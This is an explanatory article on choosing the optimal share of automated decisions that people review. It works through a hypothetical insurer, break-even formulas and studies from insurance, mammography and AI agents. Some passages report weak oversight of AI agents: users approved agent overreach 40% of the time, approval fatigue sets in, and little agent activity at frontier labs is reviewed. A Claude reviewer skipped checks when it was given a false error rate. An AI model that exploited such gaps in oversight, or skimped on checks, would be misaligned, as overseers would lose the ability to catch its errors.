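# How Much Human Review of Automated Decisions Is Optimal

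## What human review of automated decisions does and costs

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a software system's decisions and corrects those that are wrong. An organisation that automates many decisions can seldom afford to check them all, so it has to choose what share to review. Decision theory treats that choice as a problem of expected loss. Every review has a cost, but it prevents harm only if the decision was wrong, the mistake would have done harm and the reviewer noticed it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly define human oversight as people monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

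### One claim and five quantities

A hypothetical insurer uses software to decide 1,000,000 claims a year. When the software refuses to pay a policyholder's medical bill, either the refusal goes out at once or an employee reviews the file first. If the refusal is a mistake and the employee catches it, the insurer pays the bill and the policyholder never learns of the mistake. If the employee misses the mistake or nobody reviews the file, the policyholder pays out of pocket or goes without treatment, and the insurer may later spend money on complaints and corrections.

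Five quantities describe what can happen to this claim. The review rate (r) is the share of automated decisions that a person checks before they take effect. The error probability (p) is the chance that an automated decision is wrong. At the insurer, it is 6% for 100,000 high-risk claims, 1% for 300,000 medium-risk claims and one sixth of 1% for the other 600,000. The detection rate (d) is the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong decision notices and corrects it, here 0.6. Severity (L) is the average total loss to everyone harmed by one uncorrected error, here $1,500. The review cost (c) is the cost of having a person check one decision, here $5.

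A detection rate of 0.6 means that reviewers miss four errors in ten. An experiment with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by taking actions on a computer, produced a similar rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group saw permission prompts for 238 actions that overstepped what the agent should have done. They approved 96 (40.3%) and so stopped about 60%. This result makes 0.6 plausible but doesn't confirm it for any insurer, because the analysis was exploratory and approving an agent's actions is a different job from checking insurance claims.

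A firm can measure its own detection rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers receive materially wrong proposals and the software blocks the proposed actions, so mistaken approvals have no consequences. It also points out that if approvals are a formality, the system is more autonomous than the firm's policy describes. A firm that reviews every claim but detects almost no errors still pays $5 a claim for review that protects almost nobody.

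A firm that misjudges the quality of its reviewers may also plan the wrong amount of review. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated what share of cases AI agents must hand to a person to reach a given level of reliability. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person. Meeting a fixed reliability target therefore takes more review as reviewers get worse. Minimizing expected loss can instead mean less review, because each check catches fewer errors for the same money.

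### Expected loss in numbers

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Among 1,000 high-risk claims, the software gets 60 wrong on average, and each error costs $1,500. Without review, the expected loss is 60 × $1,500 = $90,000, or $90 a claim. If employees review all 1,000, they catch 36 errors and miss 24. The missed errors cost $36,000 and the reviewing costs $5,000, for a total of $41 a claim. For a low-risk claim, the expected cost is $2.50 without review and $6 with it.

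If the insurer picks claims for review at random within a group, the expected cost per claim is

rc + p(1 − rd)L

The first term is the cost of reviewing. In the second, rd is the chance that somebody both checks a wrong decision and catches the error, so p(1 − rd) is the chance that an error gets through. With no review at all, the insurer's three groups look like this:

| Group | Claims a year | Error probability | Expected errors | Expected loss |
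|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 100,000 | 6% | 6,000 | $9.0 million |
| Medium-risk | 300,000 | 1% | 3,000 | $4.5 million |
| Low-risk | 600,000 | 1/6% | 1,000 | $1.5 million |
| All claims | 1,000,000 | 1% on average | 10,000 | $15.0 million |

In this model, a reviewer never turns a right decision into a wrong one, but Gaube and colleagues stress that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The model also has a constant detection rate, although real reviewers catch a larger or smaller share of errors depending on their workload and on how often the software errs.

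### Review, audit and appeal

The review rate counts only checks that come before a decision takes effect. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight: a person halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm. In what they call systemic oversight, developers and others look at results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. An audit is a form of systemic oversight. It usually comes too late for a policyholder whose bill the insurer has already refused, and mostly helps by making errors less likely in later claims. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises what 93 health insurers told US state insurance regulators: 59 audit their AI models and 25 do not.

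An appeal differs from other kinds of review because the person who suffers the error has to start it. In a presentation to US insurance legislators, Carroll (2025) cited figures from the health-policy organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people. Patients appealed 11.7% of refusals of prior authorization, which is the insurer's consent to a treatment before it takes place, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed a little under one in ten refusals.

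These figures don't show that four refusals in five were wrong, since patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, and the figures cover all refusals, whether or not software made them. They do show how few refusals are appealed. Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, because someone whose claim the software wrongly paid has no reason to complain. In the model, the possibility of appeal makes a wrongful refusal less severe, because some victims get their money back, though often after a delay.

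### The firm's cost and everyone's cost

Much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on people outside the firm that made it. In another KFF survey that Carroll cited, 26% of patients with a denied claim reported significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the care their doctors recommended, 24% reported a decline in health and 55% paid more than they had expected. A decline in a patient's health does not affect an insurer's accounts unless it costs the insurer money, for example through a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of a customer.

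The invented insurer bears $600 of the $1,500 that an average error costs. Policyholders and others bear the remaining $900. The insurer also pays the whole cost of reviewing. Two simple policies, checking nothing and checking everything, already come out differently depending on whose costs one adds up:

| Cost per year | No review | Review of every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | $0 | $5.0 million |
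| Errors, borne by the insurer | $6.0 million | $2.4 million |
| Errors, borne by others | $9.0 million | $3.6 million |
| **Total for the insurer** | **$6.0 million** | **$7.4 million** |
| **Total for everyone** | **$15.0 million** | **$11.0 million** |

Full review would save society $4 million a year but cost the insurer $1.4 million. If an insurer considered only its own finances and had to choose between reviewing every decision and reviewing none, it would review none.

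The private optimum is the review rate that minimises the firm's own expected cost. The social optimum is the rate that minimises expected cost to everyone, including the firm. Either can fall between the two extremes in the table, because the insurer can review some groups of claims and not others, using a break-even rule for the single decision to determine where to stop. The two optima would be the same if the firm bore the whole $1,500, and liability law is one way to make it bear the missing $900. A firm can also review more than is socially optimal. When the insurer pays a claim it should have refused, it loses money that somebody else gains, so it may spend more on preventing such payments than the mistake costs society as a whole.

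### How much checking AI systems receive

Surveys of working AI systems mostly count how many organisations keep a person involved, which is easier to find out than the share of decisions the person checks. The most detailed survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), covers AI agents. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on experts, operators or users to judge whether outputs were correct. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes about ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

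Neither figure measures the share of decisions that people review. The 74% includes checks during development, and an agent can do something harmful in its second step. The researchers recruited participants largely through professional networks and events, and they present their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The interviews come closer to the insurer's choice. In some of the systems, a second AI model scores how confident it is in each output. Experts review the low-confidence cases, and the team also draws a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The two groups therefore have different review rates, and the random sample can reveal errors in cases that scored high. Pan and colleagues also describe an agent for insurance approvals whose developers learn of its mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses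 or patients who wait too long for approval. Such a firm has to choose a review rate without good estimates of p or L.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) that customers' agents made through the company's models. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, and one likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. New users of the company's coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from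 approving each action to watching and stepping in. These figures cover only one company's customers, and the company's own model did the classifying. "In the loop in some way" is also a much looser standard than a check before the decision takes effect.

The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 84% of the 93 American health insurers in the regulators' survey use AI. Among the 76 that sell individual major medical plans, Humphreys counted 29 that use, plan to use or are exploring AI for automatic decisions on non-fraudulent claims. In Europe, the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers already use generative AI, though most of those are at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, said in its announcement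 (EIOPA, 2026) that the expansion was happening "with strong human oversight", but the announcement gave no rate for that oversight.

At the low end of review rates, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

Even a reliable count of reviewed decisions would not show what share of errors reviewers catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They describe an "approval fatigue" in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

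### Other ways to prevent the loss

Review is one of several precautions, and the others act on different parts of the formula. A firm can lower severity by making decisions easy to reverse. The insurer could, for example, hold a large payment for a few days before releasing it. Reversal has limits once a decision has reached the outside world, because resetting the software does not bring back a payment it has already sent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents and judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35.

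A firm can also decline to automate the decisions it fears most. The American insurers appear to do something like this with refusals. Humphreys found that 52 of the 76 with individual plans use, plan to use or are exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, while only 9 do so to deny them. Pan and colleagues found milder versions of this caution, such as agents that may read a company's live systems and write reports for engineers but cannot change anything.

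The firm can instead improve the model. If the invented insurer halved every error probability, it would prevent 5,000 errors without any review and save society $7.5 million a year, before the cost of the improvement. Review would then be worth less. Checking every claim would still cost $5 million, but it would catch 3,000 errors instead of 6,000 and avoid only $4.5 million in losses. Full review, which had been better for society than no review, would now be slightly worse.

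## When reviewing one more decision is worth its cost

The insurer can do better than checking every claim or checking none if it asks of each claim whether a review is worth its price. The price is c. The return is the loss that a review prevents on average, which is the chance that it catches an error (pd) multiplied by the severity (L). So review pays when

pdL > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c/(dL). That ratio is the break-even error probability.

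A review costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $54 if the claim is high-risk (0.06 × 0.6 × $1,500), $9 if it is medium-risk and $1.50 if it is low-risk. Society therefore breaks even at an error probability of $5 ÷ (0.6 × $1,500), or 0.56%. The insurer bears only $600 of the loss from each error, so it breaks even at $5 ÷ (0.6 × $600), or 1.39%. Medium-risk claims, at 1%, fall between these two figures, so they are the only claims for which a review is worth its cost to society but not to the insurer.

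Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss of an automated decision in a more general form:

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is severity and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(F) corresponds to the insurer's p, and E[S | H] to its L. The middle term is the chance that a failure causes harm, which at the insurer is 1 − rd. A company can lower this chance without changing the model by adding checks between a wrong output and its consequences. The formula holds only if correct outputs never cause harm and the failure rate doesn't depend on how much the company automates. Srivastava and Sah concede that the failure rate may depend on automation, for instance because firms test a system more thoroughly when they plan to let it act alone.

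They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it installed faulty software. They estimate that a fast kill switch and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million. Both figures follow from probabilities they assumed. They also infer a 98% chance of failure from the size of the loss, but a single disaster isn't enough to establish how likely it was. The case is useful mainly as a template for comparing review with testing in the same units.

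### Reviewers who overturn correct decisions

So far, the worst a reviewer can do is miss an error. Real reviewers also change decisions that were right. Let f be the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision, and suppose that doing so costs as much as any other error. Review then pays when

pdL − (1 − p)fL > c

Because correct decisions vastly outnumber wrong ones, even a small f matters. Of the 300,000 medium-risk claims, the software gets 297,000 right. Reviewing the group costs $1.5 million and prevents $2.7 million of loss, for a net gain to society of $1.2 million. At $1,500 each, 800 wrongful reversals would cancel that gain, and 800 is only 0.27% of the correct decisions, or about one in 370. For high-risk claims, the break-even rate is about 3.5%. Both rates are higher if a wrongful reversal mostly moves money from the insurer to a policyholder, since society as a whole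 then loses less.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review pays if

q < 1 − r_H − c/L

where q is the probability that the software's output is correct and r_H is the probability that the output is still wrong after review. (Despite the letter, r_H has nothing to do with the review rate.) It combines the errors that reviewers miss with the ones they introduce, so in the insurer's terms r_H = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. Substituting that, and 1 − p for q, gives back the inequality above.

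Lonkar's compact version can mislead a firm that treats r_H as a fixed property of its reviewers. Suppose the insurer's reviewers never spoil a correct decision, and 2.4% of high-risk claims are still wrong after they check them. If the insurer applied that 2.4% to the medium-risk claims, it would conclude that review is worth its cost only where the software is right less than 97.3% of the time. The software is right on 99% of those claims, so the insurer would not review them. But medium-risk claims contain far fewer errors to miss, and only 0.4% of them are still wrong after review. With that figure the cut-off is 99.3%, so review is worth its cost.

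Lonkar's paper contains proofs but no data. It recommends that firms count separately the errors reviewers fix, the errors they accept, and the correct outputs they change. A firm that counts only interventions can't tell whether its reviewers are fixing errors or introducing them.

### Why identical cases call for all or nothing

For a group of claims that all have the same p, and with f back at zero, the earlier formula for the expected cost per claim rearranges to

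pL + r(c − pdL)

Cost is linear in the review rate r. For medium-risk claims, society's cost is $15 − $4r and the insurer's is $6 + $1.40r. Reviewing half the group gives society half the possible saving, so if the first review is worth paying for, the last one is too. The best review rate is therefore either 0 or 1, unless the two cost the same, in which case any rate between them is equally good.

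Factories have used this result for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out for incoming parts in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Under his rule, a factory inspects every part if the share that is defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one into production, and inspects none if the share is smaller. This was an argument against the common practice of inspecting a fixed sample from every batch. The rule has no d because Deming assumed that inspectors find every defect. If reviewers also caught every error, society's break-even point for the insurer would fall from 0.56% to 0.33%.

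Srivastava and Sah instead derive an optimal level of automation between the extremes, where a little more automation saves as much in running costs as it adds in expected loss. This requires some of the costs or probabilities to follow a curve, and they assume the curves without estimating them. The insurer's costs and probabilities follow straight lines, but some would curve if the detection rate fell as reviewers got busier.

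*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer behaves in an all-or-nothing way, though the reviewer was choosing how thoroughly to check one document, not how many documents to check. Lijo's theory predicted that if longer checks find more errors, with diminishing returns, effort should rise smoothly with the error rate. The share of documents that go out with errors should also stay the same however good the drafter is, until the drafter is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

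The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It received short briefs containing nine figures about three companies, some with one planted mistake, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client counted as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so a full check took 27 minutes and broke even when 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained a mistake.

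When the prompt stated the true error rate, the model made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always did. This wasn't quite optimal, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted mistakes, but Lijo estimates that one lookup would have beaten both extremes by less than a minute per brief at 2% and by about four minutes at 5%. The prompt also stated the costs, so the experiment shows that one model acts on the figures it is given. It involved no human reviewers.

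### Risk scores and the review rate

Claims differ, and a risk score estimates p for each one, so the insurer can apply the break-even rule claim by claim and review those that score above the threshold. The threshold then determines the review rate, which is the share of claims that score above it.

With society's threshold of 0.56%, all the high-risk and medium-risk claims are worth reviewing, or 40% of the total. With the insurer's threshold of 1.39%, only the high-risk claims are worth reviewing, or 10%.

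| Claims reviewed | Review rate | Errors left uncorrected | Insurer's cost | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10,000 | $6.0 million | $15.0 million |
| High-risk | 10% | 6,400 | **$4.34 million** | $10.1 million |
| High-risk and medium-risk | 40% | 4,600 | $4.76 million | **$8.9 million** |
| All | 100% | 4,000 | $7.4 million | $11.0 million |

The insurer saves $1.5 million in review costs by stopping at 10%, but fails to prevent $2.7 million in losses. This looks sensible in its own accounts because it bears only $1.08 million of those losses. Policyholders and others bear the remaining $1.62 million.

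Scores are valuable even though they don't correct errors. If the insurer knew only that 1% of all its claims go wrong, the choice would again be between reviewing no claims and reviewing all of them, the first and last rows of the table. Sorting the claims into three groups saves society $2.1 million a year compared with reviewing all of them, and saves the insurer $1.66 million compared with reviewing none. The best review rate for society falls from 100% to 40%, and the best rate for the insurer rises from 0% to 10%.

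A firm with too few reviewers can also use scores to choose which decisions to review. With staff for 200,000 reviews a year, the insurer would serve society best by checking all the high-risk claims and 100,000 of the medium-risk ones. Each additional review would then be worth $4 more than it costs.

The idea of a threshold for single cases comes from machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can pass a blurred letter to a person instead of naming it, which engineers call the reject option. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows that the best rule is to reject a character when the probability of the most likely letter falls below a cut-off, which depends on the cost of a rejection relative to that of a mistake. If a rejection costs c, a mistake costs L, and the human reader never errs, the machine should reject whenever the chance of a mistake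 exceeds c/L. This is Deming's ratio, applied to one character instead of a batch of parts.

Many systems estimate the chance that the answer is yes, not the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a score gives the probability that a claim deserves payment. Software that picks the more likely answer is most often wrong when the score is near 50% and seldom wrong near 0% or 100%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) therefore uses two thresholds. The software refuses claims below the lower threshold, pays claims above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. At society's break-even point, the insurer's software could decide a claim unaided only if the score was below 0.56% or above 99.44%.

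As the band widens, the added cases are closer to certain, so each further review is worth less. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the probabilities are accurate. The band should be symmetrical only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment, the insurer should require more certainty to refuse a claim without review than to pay one.

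### One reader or two in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a risk threshold on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in full. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support, and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

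The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval is below that limit. The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

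*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) compares earlier analyses of the trial, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with double reading. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. Sending nine in ten examinations to one reader instead of two would cut the number of readings by 45%, so the threshold can account for nearly all of the reduction. None of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

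Under the break-even rule, the second reader counts as the review. That reader prevents harm only when the first one misses a cancer, and examinations with low scores contain few cancers. MASAI is good evidence that a programme can withdraw the second reader from those examinations without a large increase in missed cancers. The trial can't isolate the threshold's contribution, because the AI system also helped the remaining radiologist. Every examination in the trial still had at least one human reader.

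*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British modelling study, does include that step. It simulates 100,000 women invited to screening at age 50. Two human readers plus AI produced the largest health gain but weren't worth the cost. Replacing both readers with AI was the most cost-effective option. Scaled up to one year's first-time invitees, it gave a net benefit of £26.29 million, almost all of it (£26.01 million) from savings rather than better health. According to the paper, the accuracy gains may shrink in routine practice. Because the health gain is so small, even modest shrinkage could turn it into a health loss.

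### When the scores are wrong

A score is calibrated if it matches the real error rate, so that one in a hundred of the claims that score 1% is wrong. The break-even rule needs calibrated scores because it compares each score with an amount of money. If the insurer's scores were half what they should be, the medium-risk claims would score 0.5% and fall below society's threshold of 0.56%. A firm following the social rule would then skip them, at a net cost to society of $1.2 million a year. If the scores were four times too high, the low-risk claims would score 0.67%, and the firm would review all 600,000, spending $3.0 million to prevent $0.9 million of loss.

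A consistent distortion in the scores is easy to correct. If every score is half the true probability, the firm can halve the threshold. A score that hardly varies between good and bad cases is a worse problem, because no threshold can separate them. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about which parts of a case to send to a person. Human review adds little when an AI assessment is biased but ranks cases in the same order as people would.

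They tested their method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human judgements on three of ten aspects of a paper, combined with AI assessments of all ten, predicted the reviewers' overall score almost as well as human judgements on all ten did. A language model had extracted the human judgements from old reviews, so the result may overstate how well the method works. Still, if the insurer's reviewers could catch just as many errors by checking only a few fields, for less than $1.50 a claim, even the low-risk claims would be worth checking.

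The meaning of a score can also change when a supplier updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography model on past examinations. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. If a clinic reserves its second reader for examinations that score 10, the update would change which examinations get a second reading, even though the clinic's rule stayed the same.

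Lijo's experiment tested how a wrong error rate affects an AI reviewer. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% and the true rate was 30%, the model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes of later damage, based on the time values in the prompt. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

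Lijo's theory implies that trusting the software ten times too much costs almost five times as much as trusting it ten times too little, so a firm in doubt should err towards trusting it less. This advice doesn't apply to the insurer, because Lijo's checkers can shorten or lengthen a check, whereas the insurer buys whole reviews at $5 each. The insurer's loss therefore depends on how many claims end up on the wrong side of the threshold. It has twice as many low-risk claims as medium-risk ones, and reviewing the low-risk group needlessly costs society $2.1 million, more than failing to review the medium-risk group does.

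A firm can protect itself against unreliable confidence scores by also checking some of the cases that look safe. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use these spot checks to guarantee that the share of errors escaping review stays within a limit α, which the firm chooses. (The paper's "audits" happen before a decision takes effect, so they are reviews in the ordinary sense.) The firm reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the others. Each error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because at γ = 5% it represents about twenty errors that mostly went unchecked. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

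Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where n is the expected number of errors and η sets how far the threshold moves each time. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the scores, although bad scores lead to more reviews. With the insurer's 10,000 errors a year, η = 0.01 and γ = 5%, the difference is at most 1.2 percentage points. A firm with 100 errors would get a bound of more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. In the team's experiments on harmful requests to language models, text annotation and data labelling, the method kept to its error targets with much less human review than the alternatives.

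A firm can use the break-even rule to choose α, which the guarantee doesn't specify. If the insurer follows society's threshold, 1,000 of its 10,000 errors escape review, so α is 10%. If it follows its own threshold, 4,000 escape, so α is 40%. The proof assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they catch only 60% of those errors, 46% of all errors go uncorrected when α is 10%.

### How accurate the estimates have to be

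An obvious objection to all this is that firms rarely know p, d or L. But the break-even rule needs to know only which side of the line a group of claims is on. For the high-risk claims, pdL could be a tenth of its assumed value and society would still want them reviewed. For the low-risk claims, it would have to be more than three times as high before review paid. The medium-risk claims are closer to the line, and for them each estimate can be wrong by this much, if the others are right:

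| Quantity | Assumed value | Society stops reviewing if it is | The insurer starts reviewing if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability (p) | 1% | below 0.56% | above 1.39% |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.6 | below 0.33 | above 0.83 |
| Loss per error | $1,500 for society, $600 for the insurer | below $833 | above $833 |
| Review cost (c) | $5 | above $9 | below $3.60 |

Society's choice therefore still holds if the estimate of any one of p, d or L is 80% too high. Smaller errors in all three can reverse it, because the three are multiplied together. If the true values are each 18% below the estimates, review of the medium-risk claims is no longer worth its cost.

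The insurer can measure the product of p and d without estimating each separately, by tracking what share of reviews lead to a justified correction. Lonkar lists this "correction yield" among the things firms should report. Review is worth its cost as long as the yield is above c/L, which for society is one correction in every 300 reviews. A random sample of 10,000 medium-risk claims would cost the insurer $50,000 to review. It should produce about 60 corrections, give or take 15, compared with the 33 needed to break even. Someone would have to check a few of the corrections, since a reviewer's new mistakes would otherwise count as successes.

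Showing that a group is safe enough to leave unreviewed takes more evidence. After k checks without an error, a firm can be 95% confident only that the error probability is below roughly 3/k. Lijo uses this to work out how many clean checks a firm needs before it stops reviewing. At society's threshold, the insurer needs about 540, provided the reviewers miss no errors. Even the low-risk claims would often fail this test. One in 600 of them is wrong, so a sample of 540 has a 59% chance of containing at least one error, and the insurer would then need a larger sample. Lonkar adds that cases with a common origin, such as invoices on one supplier's template, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases.

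In Lijo's experiment, counting mistakes was worth the effort. A cheaper model had written 140 briefs without a natural mistake, so its error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well below the 4.5% at which checking broke even. In a separate comparison, a reviewer with no information about the drafter checked every line of 20 such briefs and corrected nothing. The cheaper model and its reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much as a better model alone.

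L is harder to measure, because much of the loss happens to people who never report it. But a firm can work out whether it bears more or less than $833 per error. Anyone who bears more than that is better off if the insurer pays $5 to review each medium-risk claim. The insurer bears $600, so bearing another $234 per error would make the review worthwhile for it.

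## How workload and AI accuracy change what reviewers catch

The detection rate (d) may depend on the review rate (r) and the error probability (p). The insurer example has so far used a constant detection rate of 60%. But a reviewer with twice as many files has half the time for each, and one who has just approved 200 sound decisions in a row expects the next to be sound too. If d varies with r or p, then so do the value of a check and the best number of checks.

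### When each extra review weakens the others

Suppose the insurer can't tell its claims apart. It picks claims for review at random, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. To review more of them it lengthens shifts and takes on less experienced staff, still at $5 a review, and the detection rate falls along a straight line:

d = 0.8 − 0.5r

Reviewers then catch a share rd of all errors, or 0.8r − 0.5r². This share peaks at 32% when the insurer reviews 80% of its claims. Reviewing every claim costs another $1 million a year and catches only 30% of errors.

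| Review rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Insurer's cost | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0% | **$6.0 million** | $15.0 million |
| 47% | 0.57 | 26% | $6.7 million | **$13.4 million** |
| 80% | 0.40 | 32% | $8.1 million | $14.2 million |
| 93% | 0.33 | 31% | $8.8 million | $15.0 million |
| 100% | 0.30 | 30% | $9.2 million | $15.5 million |

The social optimum is 47%, well short of the rate that catches the most errors. One more review catches an error with probability pd, but it also makes every other review slightly worse. After allowing for that, the gain is p(0.8 − r), and reviewing should stop when

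p(0.8 − r)L = c

which gives r = 0.8 − 5/15, or 47%. The insurer bears only $600 per error, so even its first review, with d at 0.8, saves it just $4.80. It reviews nothing.

A firm that applied the break-even rule to its average detection rate would review far too many claims. The average review is worth doing as long as d is above one third, which holds until the firm reviews 93% of its claims. At that point, society is no better off than with no review. Fisheries have the same problem when each boat counts its own catch but not how much it reduces the catch of the others.

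The same thing can happen when software produces more decisions and the review team stays the same size. If the insurer automates 2,000,000 claims instead of 1,000,000, the best number of reviews is still about 467,000, so the best review rate halves to 23%. Keeping the rate at 47% would send the team 933,000 files and reduce d to one third.

Risk scores still help, but the insurer should use them differently when d falls as reviewers take on more claims. If the insurer reviews only its high-risk claims, r is 10%, d is 0.75 and reviewers catch 4,500 errors. If it adds all the medium-risk claims, d drops to 0.6. Reviewers then catch 1,800 errors in the added claims but miss 900 high-risk errors they would otherwise have caught. Catching 900 more errors overall is worth $1.35 million to society, but the extra reviews cost $1.5 million. The best policy is now to review every high-risk claim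 and about 117,000 of the 300,000 medium-risk ones, so the all-or-nothing result for identical cases no longer holds.

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, show how software that decides a batch of cases can choose which ones to refer to a person. For each possible workload, the software calculates how much referring each case would reduce its expected cost, given the person's accuracy at that workload. It selects the cases with the largest reductions, adds up those reductions, and then chooses the workload with the largest total. They prove this procedure is optimal if the person's accuracy at each workload is known.

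In an experiment to measure accuracy under different workloads, participants had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. They used a decision tree that, if followed without mistakes, would identify 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others. Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose, but people did not necessarily become careless, because the system classified any remaining objects at random when time ran out. A simple model, which assumes that a person follows the tree correctly for up to ten objects and the system classifies the rest at random, came within ten percentage points of the measured rates. In that model, the share of hostile objects identified falls from 87% with nine objects to 75% with fifteen, and the false alarm rate rises from 4.6% to 20%.

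So the experiment is mostly evidence about running out of time. Participants could rest between rounds, which kept fatigue down. Kaza and colleagues also discarded 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of their tasks, and those were probably the people whom the workload affected most. At an insurer, a manager who counts every assigned file as reviewed will see a high review rate and a low detection rate, when the actual problem is that reviewers had no time to open some of the files.

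### Rare errors and the reviewer's attention

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they have plenty of time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up on each image sooner when tools were rare.

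If reviewers of automated decisions behave like this, more accurate software makes each review less valuable, because errors are rarer and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. When the error rate p falls from 10% to 1%, the share caught, d, falls from 0.84 to 0.70, so a review is worth only a twelfth as much. More accurate software is still better, because errors get through in 0.3% of cases instead of 1.6%. The pattern is a reason to review less as software improves.

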